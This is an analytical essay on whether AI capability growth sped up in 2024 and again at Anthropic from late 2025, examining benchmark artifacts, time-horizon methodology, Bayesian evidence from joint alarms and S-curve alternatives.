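The chip boom of 2023 could be both an effect of the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 and a cause of the speedup in capability in 2024. The speedup came within the 15 months or so that buying chips and training a model can take, which fits a compute explanation. But after the boom, growth in new capacity fell from sixfold to 2.5-fold a year, while the ECI frontier kept its faster pace into 2026. If capacity growth were the main cause of the speedup, capability should have slowed by then.

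However, global chip sales only loosely measure how much compute frontier developers use. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so their supply could grow at a different rate from the total. Chip counts also don't measure gains in how well developers use the chips. Capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

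Several possible causes of the 2024 acceleration also arrived within a few months of each other. Epoch AI lists more compute spent on each answer, heavier use of reinforcement learning and the new models' step-by-step reasoning. No method could determine their order from quarterly data. Comparing tasks is more informative. Of Epoch AI's four capability measures, only the index built from WeirdML, a test of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. The result would fit if training methods mattered more than general growth in compute, but only about a year of WeirdML scores predates reasoning models, too few to rule out a break.

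## Measurement changes that shift every series at once

WeirdML may have shown no acceleration because the other measures sped up for reasons unrelated to AI capability. One such reason would be a common-mode artifact, which is a change in measurement or data handling that moves several series together when capability has not changed. This looks like a joint break, and pooling the series makes the false break more convincing.

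### Why averaging does not remove shared error

Averaging reduces the noise specific to each series but not the noise they share. If every series has noise variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of the average never falls below ρσ². With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.25, the standard deviation of the average can't go below 0.5. It is 0.66 for four series, 0.54 for twenty and 0.51 for a hundred.

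An analyst who has estimated ρ can allow for this floor. But an artifact that first appears after the baseline period doesn't affect the baseline residuals, so the estimate of ρ doesn't include it. Suppose a new test setup adds half a standard deviation to every series, and the noise is independent. After four readings of each series, the average of four series is 2.0 standard errors above its baseline, and the average of twenty is 4.5 above, because adding series reduces the noise but not the artifact.

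### Models, budgets and agent software

The same few models supply the data for every series, so a late or unusually strong model shifts all the residuals until the next release. Running that model more times hardly helps, because repeated attempts at a task usually have the same outcome. In their re-analysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent.

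Evaluators can also change the limit they usually set on how many tokens, or pieces of text, a model can process during a task. *More compute, more capability*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, tested the effect of raising that limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. On cybersecurity tasks, the longest task that frontier models could complete 80% of the time rose from about 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the 4.7-month doubling time that AISI had estimated earlier. An evaluator who raised the limit between two releases would record a large level break.

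The slope would change too, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at the higher token limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million. Both trends are valid, but switching a series from one limit to the other will create a break that comes only from the switch.

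A larger budget mostly helps with long tasks, because a low limit cuts those off first. It also helps more when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. A rise concentrated in long, checkable tasks may therefore come from a larger budget.

Agent software, which gives a model its tools and manages its steps, can have similar effects. METR chooses this software for each model and adjusts it to fix spurious failures. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR slightly modified its usual software for o1-preview and o1, the first reasoning models. That change coincides with the suspected break in 2024.

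*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compared five models on the same tasks under METR's old and new software. With the new software, the horizon fell by 35% for GPT-4o and 17% for o3, rose by 34% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and changed by 7% or less for the other two. METR found that GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher under the old software, which suggests that the software did affect them. But the five horizons did not all move in the same direction, as they would have in a shared shift. On a revised set of tasks, the three models METR compared had almost the same horizons under the old and new software.

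### Revised tests and calculations

In January 2026, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The number of tasks that take a human at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31. The table shows the time horizons of seven models on both suites.

| Model | Old suite (minutes) | New suite (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
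| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

METR's revision lowered the time horizon estimates for older models and raised them for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The revision itself was not evidence that AI had recently sped up, although an online post, *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, called the faster estimates the most relevant news in it.

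Mixing the two versions of the suite would be worse. Between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, the horizon rose 1.5-fold on the old suite and 1.8-fold on the new one. An analyst who combined o3's old value with GPT-5's new one would find a 2.3-fold rise. This kind of artifact occurs where the versions join, and using either version alone removes it.

Accounting for failed human attempts raised horizons by 28–47% in ErnestScribbler's analysis, but a change that affects every model about equally does little harm if the analyst applies it to the whole record. Errors that grow with capability do more harm. Until March 2026, a penalty in METR's calculation made the fitted success curves too shallow, which raised the horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on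 time horizon results* (2026).

Horizon estimates are most fragile for models whose horizons are close to the length of the longest tasks in the suite. When METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Correcting for errors in the human task times might lower the model's horizon by 25–40%, but would have little effect on models before Opus 4.5. A 36% reduction equals about two-thirds of a doubling, so errors of this kind could make progress seem to speed up as models reach the longest tasks.

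In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian tested METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time humans take to do it. A flexible curve shared by all the models predicted results on held-out tasks better on all twelve accuracy measures. Using the curve changed the time horizons of GPT-4-era models most, moving some outside METR's 95% intervals. Those models form much of the baseline for a break in 2024, so an analyst should check that the break appears with both the straight line and the curve.

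Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these estimates almost exactly matched the logarithms of METR's horizons (R² = 0.996), so a bend in METR's chart is unlikely to come from the conversion. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth.

The ECI trend can also bend when harder benchmarks with wrongly estimated slopes replace older ones. Analysts can check for this by repeating the test with only the benchmarks that have useful scores both before and after the suspected date.

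### Training, leaks and the choice of models

Developers can train models on the skills that tests measure. The models do improve at those skills, but reading the improvement as a gain in general capability creates an artifact. The usual sign is that tested skills improve while similar untested ones do not. A December 2025 post, *How to game the METR plot*, argues that because METR fits a logistic curve, a new model that solves just one more task is almost certain to continue the trend. If so, training aimed at a few long tasks could have a large effect.

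If test items leak into the training data, scores on public items should rise faster than scores on private ones. METR checked for this by recalculating horizons without the roughly 15% of its tasks that are public. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Most of the difference came from four machine-learning tasks, on which Opus 4.5 succeeded 0–50% of the time and Opus 4.6 86–100%.

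Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on similar tasks elsewhere. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine and that a handful of tasks can greatly change one model's horizon. The gap between public and private tasks justified investigating but did not prove a leak.

A series can also shift because its publisher changes which models it includes. METR does not promise to test every important model, and in May 2026 its list of recent models without horizons included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. If an evaluator once tested most releases but later tested only likely record-setters, the average published score would rise even if no model had improved. Applying one selection rule to the whole record removes this artifact. Epoch AI repeated its analysis of the 2024 acceleration under four such rules and reached the same broad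 conclusions each time.

### Whether the 2024 acceleration was one artifact

The accelerations in the ECI and in time horizons could share a cause in the tests themselves, so they may not be independent evidence of the same event. Around 2024, evaluators introduced many benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models are strongest. These benchmarks also tend to have steeper slopes than older ones, so they separate models more sharply. Adding them may have weighted the ECI towards the strengths of the newest models.

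Time horizons could have a similar problem even if the task suite never changed. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), combined 66 short tasks with two existing sets, HCAST and RE-Bench, which contain most of the longer tasks. If longer tasks separate models more sharply, steady progress will appear to speed up when models reach them.

Suppose a long task consists of 20 steps, all of which must succeed. When the success rate for each step rises from 95% to 97%, the success rate for the whole task rises from 36% to 54%. That is a gain of 0.76 logits for the long task, compared with 0.53 for a single step. A calculation that treated both kinds of task alike would record progress on the long tasks as 43% faster, even though the improvement per step is the same. Epoch AI found a 40% acceleration in time horizons, so such an artifact could be large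 enough to matter.

The argument is weaker for the ECI, which estimates a separate slope for each benchmark. Steeper benchmarks distort it only if those estimates are wrong or the benchmarks favour skills that do not represent general capability. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in an index made only from mathematics questions, so a shift from mathematics to coding cannot be the whole explanation. But most of that index's benchmarks date from 2024 or later, so they might favour reasoning models too.

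Another argument against a measurement artifact is that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models on the three measures that sped up. Both kinds of model came out in the same months and were scored on many of the same tests, so new tests alone would not explain the gap, although tests that favour reasoning could exaggerate it. WeirdML's steady trend fits the artifact explanation, but its record before reasoning models is too short to be strong evidence.

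Nguyen and Fithian's results do not settle the question, because their statistical model also assumes that all tasks have the same slope, meaning that they separate AI models equally sharply. A direct test would let short and long tasks have different slopes and check whether the bend remained. METR lists slopes for individual tasks as one of the reasonable changes it has not yet tried. For now, an artifact could explain part of the acceleration, and the agreement between the ECI and time horizons is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measurements would be.

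### Checks that can expose an artifact

The most direct check is to run old models from across the whole record under the new setup. In the table of METR's two suites, the geometric mean horizon rose by 23% for the five newer models and fell by 48% for the two versions of GPT-4. An analyst who estimated a conversion factor from the newer models and applied it to GPT-4 would move its horizon in the wrong direction.

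Old models do not stay available for long. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the others. An evaluator who plans to change a test should therefore run both versions on the current models while those models are still available.

Leaving out one model, developer or data source at a time shows whether a break depends on it. If the break disappears without one model, that model may have been an outlier. If it disappears without one developer's models, that developer may have made real progress that others did not share, or its models may have had some advantage on the tests. METR's calculation without public tasks is an example of leaving out a data source.

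A control series is one that a suspected artifact cannot affect. For example, AISI keeps a limit of 2.5 million tokens on its cybersecurity tasks and uses simple agent software. This understates what models can do, but it makes their time horizons comparable, and larger token budgets cannot cause the series to speed up. At this limit, doubling times were 67 to 91 days for models from the latest year, compared with the earlier estimate of 4.7 months. The two estimates cover different sets of models, but they suggest that larger budgets do not explain all of the recent acceleration.

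An evaluator could also measure horizons when models must answer without writing out their reasoning. Longer written reasoning cannot affect this series, so a break in it would point to a wider improvement. If there were no break, the result would be harder to interpret, because written reasoning may be what made the newer models more capable.

### Comparing pairs of weather stations

Subtracting one series from another removes the errors that affect both equally. Climate scientists use this to find artificial breaks in temperature records, which occur when a station moves or gets a new thermometer. Menne and Williams (2009) automated the process in *Homogenization of Temperature Series via Pairwise Comparisons*. Their algorithm does the following:

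1. Subtract the monthly temperatures of one station from those of a neighbour, and repeat this for many pairs. Most of the weather cancels out.
2. Search each series of differences for breaks.
3. Find the station that the affected pairs have in common, and attribute the break to it.
4. Estimate the size of the break from several neighbours, and correct the station's record if the estimate is reliable.

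With four stations A, B, C and D, a new thermometer at B would create breaks in the pairs A–B, B–C and B–D but not in the pairs without B. The usual alternative was to compare each station with an average of its neighbours, but a fault at one neighbour can distort that average. In simulations, the pairwise method gave fewer false alarms.

The method relies on most neighbours not having the same fault at the same time. If an analyst applied it to the four capability measures that Epoch AI tested, the three that sped up in 2024 would broadly agree with one another, while every pair that included WeirdML would show a break. The method would therefore identify WeirdML as the faulty series, which would be wrong if the other three shared an artifact.

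### Filtering errors from GPS networks

Networks of fixed GPS receivers measure slow movements of the ground. Some errors, such as those in satellite orbits, can make every station in a region appear to move together. Wdowinski and colleagues (1997), in *Southern California Permanent GPS Geodetic Array*, removed these errors with a simple filter. They subtracted each station's long-term movement, averaged the residuals across stations for each day, and subtracted that daily average from every station's record. The filtered records showed more clearly how the 1992 Landers earthquake had displaced the stations and how the ground continued to move afterwards.

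If every AI series rises by the same amount, such a filter removes the rise entirely, as does subtracting the average benchmark residual. If only m of p series rise by δ, the filtered rise in each is δ(1 − m/p), and the others appear to fall by δm/p. When 15 of 20 benchmarks rise, for example, the filter removes three-quarters of their rise and makes the other five appear to fall by three times what remains. Pairwise differences also miss an equal speed-up in two series, because it doesn't change the difference between them.

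Seismometers record when an earthquake happened, so GPS researchers can reduce this problem by fitting the earthquake's effect at each station before they calculate the average. Earthquakes also move nearby stations more than distant ones. A general acceleration in AI, however, has no independently recorded date and may affect most benchmarks by similar amounts.

Analysts of AI progress often know when the measurements changed. METR keeps a dated log of corrections, so an analyst can include a separate term for each correction, estimate its size from models run with and without it, and keep the rest of the movement that the series share. This works poorly when a measurement changes at the same time as a suspected break. To separate the measurement change from the break for o1-preview, an evaluator would have to run it with METR's unmodified software, but OpenAI has withdrawn the model.

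## Judging whether a joint break is more credible than a single alarm

When several series speed up together, the cause may be a real break, noise or a shared artifact. Bayes' rule turns a pattern of alarms into a probability for each explanation. The analyst has to supply the probability of a break before seeing the data (the prior) and the chance that each series would raise an alarm with and without a break.

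### From alarms to probabilities

Suppose breaks occur about once every five years, so the prior for any one quarter is 5%. An analyst tests three series, and each signals with probability 0.6 if there was a break and 0.1 if there was not. One alarm considered alone gives a probability of

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%.

Odds are easier to work with when there are several series. The prior odds are 1 to 19. Each alarm multiplies them by 0.6/0.1 = 6, and each silent series multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

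| Alarms | Silent series | Odds of a break | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not tested | 6/19 | 24% |
| 1 | 2 | 6 × 0.44²/19 | 6% |
| 2 | 1 | 6² × 0.44/19 | 46% |
| 3 | 0 | 6³/19 | 92% |

The same alarm implies a 24% probability of a break for someone who sees only that series, but 6%, barely above the prior, for someone who knows that the other two had no alarms. Alarms in all three series are convincing together, even though each alone would probably be false.

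The prior still matters with three alarms. If it were 1%, they would give 69%, and if it were 20%, they would give 98%.

### What makes agreement count

Multiplying the odds this way assumes that the series err independently and that the analyst chose them before looking at the data. The table shows how much evidence three alarms provide when one of these assumptions fails.

| How the three alarms arose | Probability of a break |
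|---|---|
| Independent series, chosen in advance | 92% |
| A 2% chance of a shared artifact | 68% |
| Three alarms picked out of ten series afterwards | 43% |
| The same models in every series | 31% |
| The same data in every series | 24% |

In the artifact row, a measurement change with a probability of 2% makes each series signal as a real break would. Three alarms can then arise in three ways:

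- a real break, with probability 0.05 × 0.6³ = 0.0108
- an artifact and no break, with probability 0.95 × 0.02 × 0.6³ = 0.0041
- noise alone, with probability 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.1³ = 0.0009.

A real break accounts for 68% of the total probability of a joint alarm. Adding series hardly helps, because even a hundred alarms would not raise that share above 72%. Checks that cut the chance of an artifact from 2% to 0.5% would raise the share to 85% with only three series.

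The third row describes an analyst who watches ten series and publishes whenever at least three of them signal. Noise alone would produce at least three signals 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for signals in all of three series named beforehand. If readers learn that the other seven series did not signal, the probability of a break in all ten drops to 4%.

The fourth row assumes that a false alarm in one series raises the chance of a false alarm in each of the others from 10% to 50%, because the series share models. In the last row, the analyst calculated all three indices from one set of scores, so their three alarms count as only one.

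Agreement among the series deserves full weight only if they use separate data and models, share no artifact, and are tested with a rule that the analyst fixed in advance. AI capability series rarely use separate models.

### When a lone alarm should win

The calculation so far allows for only one kind of break, which affects every series, but a real advance may be narrow. Suppose that a general break has a prior of 5% and that a break confined to the first series also has a prior of 5%. If the first series signals and the other two do not, the probability of a general break is 5% and the probability of a narrow one is 24%. The lack of a signal in the other two series is evidence against a general break but has almost no effect on the probability of a narrow one.

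The lack of an alarm is also weak evidence against a break when a test has low power. If the other two series would signal a real break only 15% of the time, the lack of an alarm in them lowers the probability of a general break from 24% to 22%, not to 6%.

A single alarm can also be strong evidence of a general break even when several other series give no alarm. If the first series gave false alarms only 0.1% of the time, the probability of a general break after its alarm would be 86%, even if two ordinary series gave no alarm. A long, clean series with a well-established baseline may deserve more trust than three short ones that agree.

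An alarm can justify a precaution even when it is probably false. If missing a real break is nine times as bad as reacting to a false one, a precaution is worthwhile whenever the probability of a break exceeds 10%. A lone alarm with a 24% chance of being real would therefore justify a precaution.

### The acceleration of 2024

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested four measures of capability. Two were the ECI, which it extended back to March 2022 with an older result for GPT-3.5, and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. Epoch AI built the other two, a mathematics index and a machine-learning index, from answers to individual questions, using a statistical model like the ECI's. The mathematics index used the tests MATH Level 5, FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME, with extra results from the MathArena project, and the machine-learning index used WeirdML.

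Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a pair of lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, a line with at most one bend, and five smooth curves that allow progress to speed up. The smooth curves ranged from a straight line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

A flexible curve will always fit old data well, so Epoch AI judged the curves by their forecasts. In this method, called expanding-window validation, the analyst:

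1. Fits each curve to the data up to a cut-off date.
2. Measures how far its predictions miss the later data. Epoch AI chose the next six months as its main test in advance.
3. Adds one observation to the fitted data and repeats.

The earliest cut-off was January 2024 for time horizons and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI then left out observations, one at a time or in blocks, to see whether a different curve would win. It counted a curve among the best if it beat the overall winner in at least 5% of these trials.

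On the ECI, time horizons and the mathematics index, two separate lines forecast best, with reasoning models starting from a jump and following a slope two to three times as steep. Several smooth curves did nearly as well on each of these measures. The study is therefore strong evidence against progress at a steady rate since 2023, but much weaker evidence for an abrupt break. On WeirdML, a single straight line forecast best.

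Under the assumptions of the earlier example, three alarms and one silent series would give an 83% probability that the break is real. But the silent series, WeirdML, has a short record, so its test had little power to detect a break. If that test would have signalled a real break only 15% of the time, the probability rises to 91%.

Both figures are too high, because the three measures that sped up share many models, and both the ECI and the mathematics index use FrontierMath scores. Counting those two measures as one alarm gives 64%. A shared artifact in the tests would lower the figure further. Epoch AI describes its leave-one-out trials as an approximate technique, not a formal test, so nobody knows the true false-alarm rate to put into the formula.

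Later data also suggest that the break was not just a chance run of strong releases. Ordinary releases should have followed such a run, but ECI records stayed close to the steeper line until June 2026. The acceleration in the tested skills is very likely real, whether it began in April or October 2024. Whether it extends to other skills is less certain, because the three measures concentrate on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check.

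### An S-curve instead of a break

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proposed that progress follows an S-curve and may soon level off. They took the 15 models that had set time-horizon records between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂),

where h is the horizon, d the release date and γ the ceiling. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, so growth in minutes had already begun to slow by the time they wrote. Its mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential curve.

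That comparison favours the S-curve. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes, whereas METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, and Ge and colleagues note that the two errors are not directly comparable. When the error is measured in minutes, a few recent models largely determine the fit, because early horizons were so short that even a large proportional error adds little to the total. The paper also measured the error on the same 15 models used to fit the curve. Epoch AI's forecasting test is harder to pass.

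The curve also implies a ceiling that can be checked against later models. An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its steepest point, which here falls between the releases of o3 and GPT-5. Those models had horizons of 94 and 138 minutes on the suite that Ge and colleagues used, so the ceiling should be between three and five hours. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 289 minutes on that suite in the same month as the last model in their data. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

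Kinniment and colleagues used new and harder tasks, so the comparison is inexact, but 27 hours is about six times the highest plausible ceiling. When METR last changed its task suite, none of the seven horizons compared shifted by more than a factor of 2.4, so a change of tasks is unlikely to reconcile the 27 hours with the original curve.

Ge and colleagues also proposed a two-part model,

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

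in which base ability and reasoning ability each follow an S-curve, and the reasoning term applies only to reasoning models. The fit put the steepest point in November 2024 for base ability and in June 2026 for reasoning.

This version in effect accepts the break. On a logarithmic scale, growth along a single S-curve or a product of several can only slow down, so neither can produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found in log horizons. The two-part model can, because its reasoning term starts with o1-preview in September 2024. It predicts that the faster pace will fade unless another breakthrough follows, but the doubling time in November 2026 shows no sign of this yet. Ge and colleagues aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

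### Anthropic's pace since October 2025

The evidence for a second acceleration comes largely from one company. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

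According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), the main estimate was that the AECI had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

The second range is wider because the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. The estimate also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, and METR found that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An analyst who reads only the interval would consider steady progress almost impossible, but the wider range goes down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration.

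Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the gap. The figures for Anthropic's earlier progress may be too low, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR also warned that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated, and that overfitting to them or an unusually slow earlier period could have inflated the estimate.

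METR also relied on evidence beyond the AECI, but outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including intermediate measures and estimates of algorithmic progress, saying it could help other developers go faster. Readers can treat METR's judgement as testimony from people who saw more than they could publish, but not as an alarm independent of the AECI, because the same team weighed both. Not everyone on the team agreed with the judgement.

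Some facts make that testimony more credible. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no other payment, and METR kept control of its own conclusions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration. One member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

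The evidence that Anthropic sped up is also stronger than the evidence that its pace doubled, because the 95% interval lies entirely above 1 but extends on both sides of 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that doubling matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research.

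### A jump or a lasting change of slope

Part of the apparent acceleration could be a one-off jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looks only at public models can argue that Claude Mythos Preview was a step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. But the scores of models Anthropic had not released, which METR dated by when most employees gained access, made a lasting change of slope more plausible than a jump alone. An earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 when newer internal models were included.

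A jump combined with a smaller change of slope remains possible. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, refitted METR's graph without the smaller Sonnet models and allowed for a jump at Mythos. The later slope was 1.63 times the earlier one. This rose to 1.69 when the new slope started ten weeks after the first version of Mythos, to give researchers time to benefit from using it. Both figures are well within METR's range, so the refit still shows an acceleration, though of a different shape and size.

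With one year of data, it is hard to tell whether the AECI's trend only became steeper or also jumped. METR's line rises by about 29 points a year after October 2025, which implies about 15 points a year before. A year at the new pace puts the AECI about 14 points above the old trend. It would end the year in almost the same place if it jumped nine points halfway through and then rose at 1.63 times the old rate. If both patterns continued for another year, they would differ by about four points, enough to notice if Anthropic's models scatter as little as records on the ECI.

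The slope also depends on which models are included. When dprkay left out Mythos and fitted mainly the Opus models, the later slope was nearly 35 points a year, steeper than the 27 to 29 along the Mythos line. The Opus models can't keep up that pace without overtaking Mythos, so they may have been catching up, perhaps by learning from the larger model's outputs. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently, but also says the whole pattern might be noise. No test has shown that the refit predicts new models better than METR's line.

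### Whether the second break is joint

A deeper objection concerns which break METR measured. After METR published its assessment, nostalgebraist (2024) separated the public ECI by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. OpenAI's frontier roughly doubled its pace in 2024, and Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. The industry frontier followed OpenAI's after the first break and Anthropic's after the second, and its pace did not double twice. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

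The estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this account, since including companies that did not speed up would dilute Anthropic's change. METR's findings partly fit it too. METR judged that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025, and it confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute. But it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration still under way in October 2026 to AI, and a training method that arrived late would not explain that. METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

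The evidence from other capability series is mixed. Epoch AI's frontier had shown no second bend by June 2026. The latest doubling time for horizons is 3.6 months, only about 10% shorter than the roughly four months before Claude Opus 4.5, and the variants ErnestScribbler tried moved the doubling time by almost as much. But the research-skills test TasteVal had a break in December 2025, and AISI found faster growth in cybersecurity horizons even at a fixed token limit.

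Data from inside companies cast doubt on the cause and breadth of the change. Grendel1209 (2026) points out in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that OpenAI's researchers use far more tokens and write far more code than they did in July, yet the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If AI assistance had doubled Anthropic's pace, OpenAI should probably have gained substantially from similar tools. This evidence is indirect because the number of experiments doesn't measure their quality.

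Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from the ECI with those for real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not be evidence about pace, but OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation implied. Four months is too short to establish a trend, but the comparison does support METR's caution about applying its result beyond well-specified tasks.

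Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, takes the acceleration as real and works out what it would require. If training compute grows as before, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, AI has to multiply the labour by the square of that factor, which is four to nine. Diminishing returns raise the figure to about ten. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times.

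That match is weaker confirmation than it looks. The calculation has several adjustable assumptions, and METR gave the polls little weight because staff answered them with emoji reactions on Slack. The polls also measure how fast people feel they work, while the AECI measures how good the resulting models are.

The evidence since October 2025 therefore resembles a single strong alarm more than three independent ones. Anthropic's acceleration is probably real on tasks with checkable answers, though its size is uncertain. The evidence that the whole industry has accelerated is weaker.

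A series that reinforcement learning does not affect could help identify the cause. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. If reinforcement learning alone caused the acceleration, pretraining loss should have stayed on its old trend. If AI assistance sped up all of Anthropic's research, the loss should also have begun to fall faster, though perhaps some months later, because pretraining improvements take longer to reach a finished model.
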